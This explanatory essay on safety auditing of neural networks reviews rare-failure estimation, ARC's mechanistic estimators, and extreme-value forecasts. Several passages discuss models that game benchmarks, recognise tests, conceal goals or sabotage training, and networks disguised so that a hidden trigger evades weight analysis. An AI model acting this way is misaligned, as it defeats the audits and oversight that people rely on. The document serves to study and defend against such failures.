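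Learning mechanics could still help researchers who study what the parts of a network mean. Simon and colleagues suggest that it could test working assumptions of circuit research, such as the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, or that a mechanism sits in a small part of the model. It could also explain how mechanisms form during training, much as evolution explains why organisms have their parts. In return, circuit research gives the theory phenomena to explain, and induction heads and the Fourier waves of modular addition have already prompted theoretical work.

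A critic in an online discussion of mean-field theory doubts that it contributes even this much. The theory maps one raw distribution, the data, to another, the neurons. The critic argues that only coarse properties of the data affect this mapping, and that none of them distinguishes intelligent data from garbage. On this view, the resulting practical laws, such as rules for setting learning rates, hold for almost any data and so explain nothing about intelligent behaviour.

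This is a fair description of muP, since the argument for scaling the learning rate as 1/N does not depend on what the training text means. It is less fair to the account of modular addition, where the task's symmetry enters the equations and the waves follow from it. If someone already understands the data, the theory can extend that understanding to the network. Simon and colleagues accept that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning. Nobody has a description of ordinary text comparable to the symmetry of a clock, so the critic's objection applies to language models for now.

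### Explanations that no person reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims for an algorithm to understand a network fully, and does not think that a person has to understand the explanation. It says almost all other interpretability research pursues partial understanding by humans. A person could follow a simple structure, such as a network that outputs 1 only if three independent conditions hold, but ARC expects most of the structure in real networks to be far too complex for that. In *AlgZoo*, ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability".

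*AlgZoo* also suggests that researchers have neglected the full understanding of small models partly because of confusion about what "explanation" means. ARC avoids this confusion by judging an explanation by the estimate it yields. Nobody then has to decide whether an account feels illuminating, and failure is easy to recognise, as with the partial circuit explanation of the 432-weight network.

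The argument for unreadable explanations is that a person can hold only a small part of a large network in mind, and the part left out may be the one that matters. People already rely on calculations they cannot read. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, a computer checked far more cases than anyone would want to check by hand, but mathematicians could still understand why checking them was enough to prove the theorem. Nobody has yet proved that ARC's estimates are accurate for trained networks.

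De Regt's criterion does not clearly rule out such explanations. The calculation could fit the evidence, and it would rest on an intelligible theory, since a person can learn how cumulants work. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article criticizes de Regt for never making clear what it means for an explanation to be "based on" a theory. ARC's explanations would provide understanding if this only requires the calculation to follow principles that people understand, but not if somebody also has to see how the conclusion follows.

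A person could query an aggregate explanation. ARC's matching sampling principle requires the explanation to work for randomly chosen contexts, so the person could ask for the average output in one context and then in another. This would help them predict quantities and learn what changes them. They might also delete part of the explanation and see how far the estimate moves, which would give them some idea of why the average is high rather than low. But they would need to ask the right questions, whereas somebody who understood the network might notice a problem they had not thought to ask about.

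Simon and colleagues take the opposite side in responding to the suggestion that AI will understand itself before people do. They argue that safety requires some human oversight unless people trust AI systems to police themselves, and that a theory humans can follow gives them a way to provide it. They also think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. That forecast looks less secure now that an internal OpenAI model has refuted one of the conjectures about mechanistic estimators. The argument about oversight does not depend on the forecast, because people would still need a theory they could understand to check an AI's conclusions, even if AI made the breakthroughs alone.

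Experiments on people are needed to show whether a readable theory helps its readers. Mei and colleagues, Rubin and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues compared their predictions with the behaviour of networks, which tests whether a theory is accurate but not whether it helps people understand. Tigges and colleagues came closer by testing their descriptions of neurons on a reader, but that reader was another language model. A similar test for mean-field theory could give one group of people the formula for the cubic task and another group only the learning curves of a few networks. Both groups would then judge, without calculating, whether 3,000 examples would still be enough for a network twice as wide. If the group with the formula did no better, the formula would be a poor way to explain networks to people, even though it predicts their behaviour well.

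## Estimating rare failures

Suppose a model fails on one input in 10 million. The chance that a million random tests all miss the failure is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90%. If users later send the model 10 billion inputs, it will fail about 1,000 times.

After a million tests without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is still about three in a million, which would allow 30,000 failures in ten billion inputs. If the true rate is one in ten million, a tester needs about 30 million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and about a billion to measure the rate to within 10%.

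Low probability estimation is the problem of measuring such rates with far fewer runs. Every method has to replace the missing observations with an assumption, often about the shape of the distribution's tail (its most extreme values).

### Tails in random networks

The probability of an event is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. So ARC's cumulant algorithm, which estimates a network's average output from its weights, can also estimate probabilities. Wu and colleagues tested this on random networks with four hidden layers of width 256. They replaced the last activation function with a step that outputs 1 if a neuron's summed input exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise.

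The third-order algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Its relative error was under 30% even for probabilities of about one in 570,000. Sampling would need more than six million runs to be that accurate. With only 5,695 runs, sampling returns zero 99% of the time and otherwise gives an estimate at least 100 times too high. Sampling's root-mean-square error is then ten times the true probability, which is worse than the error from guessing zero every time.

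The algorithm does well here because it doesn't need samples in which the event occurs. A neuron's summed input in a wide random network is close to Gaussian, and the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian determine its tail. If the mean is 0, the sum exceeds 3 about once in 740 inputs for a standard deviation of 1, once in 32,000 for 0.75 and once in 3.5 million for 0.6. The calculation takes the same amount of work in all three cases, while sampling needs more runs in proportion to the event's rarity.

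Small departures from the Gaussian shape matter more in the tail than elsewhere. For a sum with a standard deviation of 1, a third cumulant of 0.1 raises the chance of exceeding 2 by about 12% and the chance of exceeding 3 by about 44%, and it roughly triples the chance of exceeding 5. Wu and colleagues also estimated the mean, the variance and sometimes the third cumulant from samples, and extrapolated from those. For probabilities below 1/5,695, including the third cumulant made this more accurate, but the full algorithm did better still because it calculated the cumulants more precisely.

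The same sensitivity probably explains why the method eventually fails, since a small error in a cumulant becomes a large one far out in the tail. The algorithm outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of about one in 50 million. For much rarer events, no method was significantly better than guessing zero.

### Single tokens in small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from an earlier ARC project, compared methods on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was a particular token getting the highest score as the next token. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, measured over 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs of each model. Each method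 could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

One approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare event. The better of the two versions, quadratic logit decomposition, records the last activations before the model calculates its scores and splits each into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial activations that would produce the token.

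Suppose the token appears only if both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. In 65,536 runs, each value occurs about 6.5 times, but the two almost never occur together. Recombining the parts gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, of which about 6.5 × 6.5, or 43, have both values. The estimated probability is therefore one in 100 million, which is correct if the parts are independent.

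The other approach is importance sampling, which changes the distribution of inputs to make the event common and then corrects for the change. An input made 1,000 times more likely counts a thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score. One version of their method adjusts the frequency of each token separately. Another changes whole inputs one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

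Extrapolation and importance sampling both outperform plain sampling, which records only whether the event happened. If the event never happens in 65,536 runs, plain sampling gives almost no information about its probability. Extrapolation also uses how close each run came to the event, and importance sampling draws more of the inputs that cause it. In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation.

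But it can fail completely if such inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the function as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, 1/2²⁵⁶.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated Wu and Hilton's comparison with a different measure of error, and importance sampling no longer came first. Wu and Hilton's measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned for the rarest tokens. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The newer measure stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment. Quadratic logit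 decomposition instead overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Its two parts are uncorrelated by construction, but they can still depend on each other.

Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the event's probability in stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those with the best scores for the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. If each stage keeps a tenth, eight stages give an estimate of one in 100 million. The alterations follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and a distribution with heavier tails worked better than a Gaussian. Where the fitted tail was still wrong, the method sometimes gave estimates that were far too low.

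The best method now depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. When the two errors are about equally bad, Parulekar and Liu's method does at least as well as quadratic logit decomposition. When underestimates are much worse, as they might be in a safety audit, quadratic logit decomposition does better because it tends to overestimate.

### Whole answers from chat models

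A developer who feared one particular token could block it, so later studies estimate how often a model answers a fixed question harmfully, whatever the wording. Chat models generate text partly at random, so harmful answers to a question can be rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions received at least one harmful answer.

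To estimate these probabilities, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe one. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

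Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by training a copy of the model to produce the event more often. They used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the test that was easiest to check, which looked for particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even with training included. The estimates were still rough. In the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events.

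The main danger is that the altered model misses some of the ways a failure can happen. Suppose a failure can happen in one way with probability 1 in 100 million and in another with probability 9 in 100 million. The altered model produces the first in half of its answers but leaves the second as rare as before. An estimate from 10,000 samples will then nearly always be close to 1 in 100 million, a tenth of the true value, and repeated estimates will agree closely. About once in 1,100 repetitions, the second kind of failure turns up and raises the estimate to 1 in 10,000. The estimates average to the true value only over far more repetitions than anyone would run.

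Other methods sample without altering the model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a technique from statistical physics that changes existing answers step by step. Yang and colleagues found that this technique produced no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, and use its activations to sample more from unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. Their method also depends on recognising early signs of the failure.

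### Forecasts from the riskiest test queries

One can also extrapolate from the riskiest queries in an ordinary test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, start from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with p = 0.001 usually looks safe when tested once, but it is much closer to failure than one with p = 0.000000001. They convert p into a score,

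ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. According to extreme value theory, the largest of many independent values tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type. For high scores, the share S of queries that score above ψ then follows

ln S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

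Under this law, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. The table gives an invented example with a factor of 0.75.

| Number of queries | −ln p of the riskiest query | p of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.0000001 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.000006 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.06 | 0.006 |

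Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, using queries that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), falling to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders with 1,000 test queries. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The tail therefore predicts rare failures better than the bulk of the data does, at least over this range.

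The longest of these extrapolations covers about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to ten billion in use would cover seven. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates of harm instead and predicted the risk on unseen queries well, but with only a little over twice as many unseen queries as test queries.

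Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast makes two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight up to the number of queries in use. The forecast is too low if the scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they rise more slowly. The second is that the test set contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Using real prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

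Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2.

### Failures with a separate cause

Suppose most queries follow the law in the table, but one in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of not containing the phrase. If it doesn't, the forecast for a million queries would put the highest p at about 0.006, even though about ten of them would have a p of 0.9. A better statistical method can't correct this forecast, because the test results would be the same if the phrase had no effect.

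Schwarzer and Niekum studied rare failures in a model that had to keep a password secret. In their experiment, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts has a 13% chance of containing at least one such attack, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance. Training the model reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, but the training data included attacks of the same kind, and an auditor who has never seen the dangerous kind of input cannot train on it.

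The other methods can miss a separate cause too.

| Method | What it assumes | When it misses a separate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation | Low-order cumulants determine the tail | The cause barely changes those cumulants |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Two parts of an activation are independent | The cause produces activations unlike any combination of the sampled parts |
| Importance sampling | The altered distribution covers every important route to the event | The search never reaches the cause |
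| Extreme-value forecast | The highest scores continue along a straight line | The test set does not contain the cause |

Cumulant propagation has an advantage because it works from the weights, which contain the cause of a failure even if no test input triggers it. But the third-order algorithm can still miss it. Suppose that, in the neuron whose sum has a standard deviation of 0.6 and exceeds 3 once in 3.5 million inputs, a separate mechanism adds 10 to the sum on one input in a million. The sum then exceeds 3 about 4.5 times as often, but its variance rises by only 0.0001 and its third cumulant by 0.001. Even if the algorithm calculated both changes exactly, its estimate of how often the sum exceeds 3 would rise by only about 10%.

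The mechanism would be obvious in the sixth cumulant, which it raises by about 1, but a layer of width 256 has about 400 billion distinct sixth cumulants. Random networks are very unlikely to contain such a mechanism, which is why a few low-order cumulants worked well in ARC's test. Training can create one, by accident or because somebody wants to hide a failure, and the algorithm would then need advice about which cumulants to check.

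## Whether aggregate explanations are enough for a safety audit

A safety audit has to support a conclusion about one particular model, because people will use that model and not an average one. The conclusion has to cover inputs nobody has tried, and it has to hold even if training rewarded the model for looking safe. It also has to address harm, since an auditor who can predict a model's loss to three decimal places may still not know whether the model would sabotage the code it writes.

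The last requirement is hard to meet with tests alone. Suppose that 1% of the models from some training process are dangerous, and that every safe model passes the audit's tests. If a dangerous model passes one time in ten, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 1% to about 0.1%. If training has taught dangerous models to pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers it only to 0.9%, and the auditor can't tell from the pass which case applies.

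### What current assessments rest on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case for low risk from misalignment in eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, on how it trained these models, and on an assessment of the models themselves. In another claim, Anthropic says it expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

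Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

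The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. The conclusion then has to rest on other evidence, and the other common sources are mostly observations of behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A company can report a good score on an alignment benchmark, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the model to game the benchmark.

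An audit also needs good evidence for its conclusion, even if the conclusion is correct. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Likewise, if an aggregate theory predicts that a model is safe, the auditor needs a reason to trust the prediction for that model, and a good fit to other networks may not be one.

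### Averages over networks and over inputs

The infinite-width theories describe what a training process usually produces. Anthropic's appeal to its earlier models is similar but less formal evidence. Such evidence can give auditors a starting probability, like the 1% above, but it cannot show which kind of model they are auditing. In Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, for example, mean accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%, which matches neither a model that checks the nesting nor one that only counts brackets.

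An average over inputs describes the model under audit, but it can hide a rare behaviour. If the model behaves differently on one input in a billion, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a score for how harmful an answer is, changes by at most one billionth. That change is too small to detect with an estimate accurate to one part in a million, yet the behaviour would occur about ten times in ten billion uses.

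An auditor can estimate the probability of the harmful behaviour, but to detect a one-in-a-billion failure, the estimate has to be accurate to well below a billionth. The auditor can also average the damage. Damage has no upper limit, so a one-in-a-billion failure that does a billion units of damage adds one unit to the average. Both methods require the auditor to define the harm beforehand, and neither makes the calculation easier.

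How much this matters depends on how much of the risk comes from rare inputs. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90% confident that current models do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If so, RohanS gives an 80% chance that this will stay true up to early superintelligence, but tentatively believes that misalignment on the few remaining inputs would still pose an existential risk above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals, although rare bad behaviour makes us more likely to end up with such systems. If Cotton-Barratt is right, an average over ordinary inputs would capture more of the risk, unless the model concealed its goals on those inputs.

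The table compares the main aggregate accounts with what an audit requires.

| Account | One particular model | Untried inputs | Training that rewarded looking safe | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width theories | Typical networks only | On average | Only if the theory includes that reward | Not directly |
| Cumulant propagation | Yes, from its weights | On average, for a stated distribution | No guarantee, since the theorems assume random weights | If a formula can define it |
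| Learning coefficient and susceptibilities | Yes | Only if someone knows the competing rules | Untested | Indirectly |
| Order parameters taken from answers | Yes | Only for similar questions | No, if the model answers differently in tests | Yes |

Cumulant propagation comes closest to being enough for a safety audit, because it starts from the weights of the audited model and needs no example of the failure. However, no version of it works on trained networks.

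### Programs that hide how they work

Cryptography would limit even a perfected method for analysing weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If they are right, someone could scramble a neural network so that no observer with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from running it.

The limit applies to macro-variables as much as to circuits. Suppose a disguised network behaves normally except when its input contains one particular 128-bit string. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ such strings, so testers will not find the right one by trying them. The disguise fails if the weights reveal anything that testing could not. If it works, no aggregate quantity that a computer can quickly calculate from the weights will differ between this network and an otherwise identical one without the exception.

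This is a worst case, and it does not imply that ordinary training disguises anything. Researchers have found recognisable structure in many trained networks. But if the cryptographers are right, no method that uses only the finished weights can be guaranteed to work on every network. An auditor who receives a model from an untrusted supplier has particular reason to worry, because the supplier may have disguised it.

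The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would avoid the limit by collecting its advice while the network trains. The last step of its plan is to train the model until the estimated probability of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small. This behaviour could include indirect harm, such as sabotaging the training of a newer model.

ARC's method would need much more access than outside auditors usually have. Jurkovic and her colleagues at METR had a written report, while ARC's method would need a record of the whole training run. That record would have to start from random weights, because a developer who begins with somebody else's finished network may inherit a hidden structure. The final step of the plan, training a model to lower the estimate, favours safe models but also dangerous ones that the estimate misses. The estimator therefore has to be accurate even for networks that were selected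 because they score low on it.

ARC hopes to break the model into pieces that cannot combine to produce deception. Checking neurons one at a time would not help, because deception can arise from many neurons together even though no single neuron can be deceptive. The pieces must be simple and look independent of one another to anyone with limited computing power. In a random network, the random weights provide most of this independence. Training makes neurons work together, and ARC still has to find pieces of a trained network that remain independent.

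### Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation

Watching training helps only if there is a structure to notice. According to ARC's no-coincidence principle, any behaviour that is extremely unlikely by a simple calculation has a structural reason. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) describes a precise version of this principle.

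A random reversible circuit turns each string of 3n bits into a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. In rare cases, no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too, so a typical circuit has about 1,000 inputs for which both strings end in ten zeros. If the outputs behaved like independent random strings, the chance of having no such inputs would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

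The conjecture is that a fast algorithm can check explanations of this property. The algorithm receives a circuit and a proposed explanation. It must accept at least one explanation for every circuit that has the property, and none for 99% of random circuits. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Checking the inputs one by one takes 2²ⁿ runs, or about 10⁶⁰ for n = 100.

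The property resembles a claim an auditor would like to verify, that no input of a certain kind leads to a certain kind of output. If the conjecture is true, Dunbar and Aaronson would take that as evidence that rare behaviours create detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models.

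Even if the conjecture is true, an auditor would still need a method for finding an explanation, because the conjecture only guarantees that one exists. An accepted explanation would also be strong evidence rather than proof, because the algorithm may wrongly accept explanations for up to 1% of random circuits.

Reversible circuits are also quite unlike neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson looked for random networks that could replace them. Such networks must give almost independent outputs for different inputs, since otherwise the rare property might not be surprising. Random ReLU networks don't meet this requirement, because their activations have a positive average that is shared across inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson show that the correlation between outputs approaches zero with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets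 this condition, and so does ReLU if we subtract its average of 0.40.

When weights are scaled to keep the signal's variance constant, two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5 have a correlation of 0.90 after ten layers of ordinary ReLU, but only about 0.05 after ten layers of ReLU with that subtraction.

The rare property proposed for these networks is that no input in a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. If the output has 20 independent entries, each input has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an all-negative output. A billion inputs should produce about 1,000 such outputs, so a network that produced none would need an explanation.

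The result offers a setting for studying the conjecture in neural networks, but it is not evidence that the conjecture is true. For most activation functions, the width has to grow exponentially with the depth, and the derivation ignores some of the smaller effects of finite width. The networks are also random, whereas training can select for a property that would almost never arise by chance, so ARC expects the explanation for a trained network to come from its training.

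### Objections to ARC's plan

One objection in David Matolcsi's 2025 series of posts on ARC's agenda is that a model's success depends on the world as well as on its weights. A model predicts text well partly because people write in regular ways, so a complete explanation of its performance would seem to require an explanation of human writing. Estimates of rare failures have a related problem, because they require a realistic distribution of the situations the model will encounter.

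ARC currently proposes to learn the input distribution from real examples and use mechanistic analysis only for the network. ARC says that in a few months the problem went from one it did not know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions, though it has spent very little time on them. The approach works better for ordinary use than for attacks, because people who try to make a model misbehave choose their inputs for that purpose, and a distribution fitted to past questions may assign almost no probability to the next attack.

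Matolcsi also questioned mechanistic anomaly detection, an older part of the agenda. This method would explain why a model performs well in training, then flag any later input on which a good-looking output has a different cause. It could expose a model that produces the right answers for the wrong reasons. But a new input nearly always engages somewhat different mechanisms, and ARC has no way so far to decide which differences matter. ARC acknowledges that nobody has stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it has largely set the work aside.

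An algorithm can't estimate the probability of harm until harm is defined. ARC wants a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or their consequences, even if the function is too slow to compute in practice. One difficulty is distinguishing actions that make the world better from actions that merely persuade the user that it is better. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes this as the most neglected part of the agenda. An auditor could start with narrower definitions of harm, such as a model's code copying a password to an outside address, but would then learn only about the harms those definitions cover.

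"Mechanistic" also has no formal definition. Hilton and colleagues had hoped to substitute a purely formal test that accepts any estimator that strictly outperforms sampling. AI systems could then have searched for such estimators without judging whether they were mechanistic. The counterexample ruled out the strongest versions of this hope, though Hilton and colleagues regard this as only a small setback for ARC's agenda. Quasi-Monte Carlo would also often pass the test, although it relies on running the network on selected inputs and is not mechanistic. In an audit, a developer could therefore present an estimator as mechanistic, and the auditor would have only an informal criterion for checking the claim.

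### A bound on what the details can do

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose adapting renormalisation to trained networks, so that an audit would not have to explain everything in the network. The auditor would choose an acceptable error and an observable, meaning a measurable quantity that bears on safety. The method would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their influence on the observable, and an upper bound on how much the discarded details could change it.

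Greenspan and colleagues call the crucial property separation of scales. Once the retained features are fixed, changing only the discarded details can move the observable by at most a small amount, ε. Suppose a model takes a harmful action only if some internal score exceeds 3, and the auditor can show that the retained features never bring it above 2. If ε is 0.5, the action cannot occur because the score stays at or below 2.5, but if ε is 2, the action might occur because the bound allows scores up to 4.

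A bound like this would suit an audit well because it would apply to an individual model, cover inputs nobody had tried, and account for mechanisms someone had hidden among the details. It would also suit dense networks, because the retained features could be patterns across many neurons. Greenspan and colleagues contrast it with current interpretability tools, which cannot guarantee anything about what they miss.

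Bounding the worst case is much harder than bounding the typical one. Suppose a description omits 10,000 details, each of which can move the score by at most 0.001. Together they move it by about 0.1 if their effects have random signs, but by as much as 10 if the effects all point the same way. Most mean-field arguments justify the smaller number, but a strict guarantee has to use the larger one unless that alignment can be ruled out. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic bound is reasonably achievable, and would ideally like a strict limit on everything below the threshold.

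The choice of what to discard can also go wrong. One proposal is to discard directions in which the activations vary little. But a mechanism that acts on only one input in a million barely changes the variance, so it could be discarded too. Greenspan and colleagues avoid this in principle by ranking features by their influence on the chosen observable. In practice, someone would have to determine that influence without having seen the mechanism active.

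So far this is a research agenda. Greenspan and colleagues expect a rigorous separation of scales in toy models and under restricted conditions, and hope to extend this to realistic networks. They see no fundamental reason why neural networks must have the fixed points that organise renormalisation in physics. The fixed-feature theory is a partial precedent, because replacing weak modes with noise barely changed the predicted test error when there were few training examples. But that result is about average error, and it did not hold with more data.

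The suggested check is to perturb the discarded directions and see whether the observable stays within its tolerance. This could quickly refute a claimed separation of scales. Passing would be weaker evidence for the separation, because random perturbations are unlikely to line up 10,000 small effects as a hidden mechanism could. Searching for the most damaging perturbation would be a better test, although it could also miss such a mechanism.

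### Audit tasks within reach

At present, aggregate methods are more useful for deciding where to look in a model than for showing that it is safe. For example, an auditor can use Arnold and Lörch's method to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. If questions about alignment, tone and length account for only half of the change in the answers, something else has also changed, and the auditor can read the answers that contribute most to the unexplained half.

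Auditors who have copies of a model saved during training could use changes in the learning coefficient or the curvature of the loss to choose which copies and components to test. A falling coefficient, like the one in Hoogland and colleagues' small transformer, would be a reason to try unusual inputs, but a steady coefficient would not justify skipping them.

Extreme-value forecasts can help auditors set a safety margin for a failure they can recognise and whose triggers are represented in the test set. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, so if the forecast is one failure in a million, the true rate could be one in 20,000. If that higher rate would be unacceptable, the forecast is not accurate enough to justify release.

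Aggregate descriptions could also make tests of circuit explanations stricter. An auditor could replace the activations of neurons outside a circuit with random noise that has the same means and covariances, instead of freezing each neuron at its average activation. If the behaviour persists on the test inputs, those statistics adequately summarise the rest of the network for this behaviour. If it disappears, the circuit depends on details that the explanation omits.
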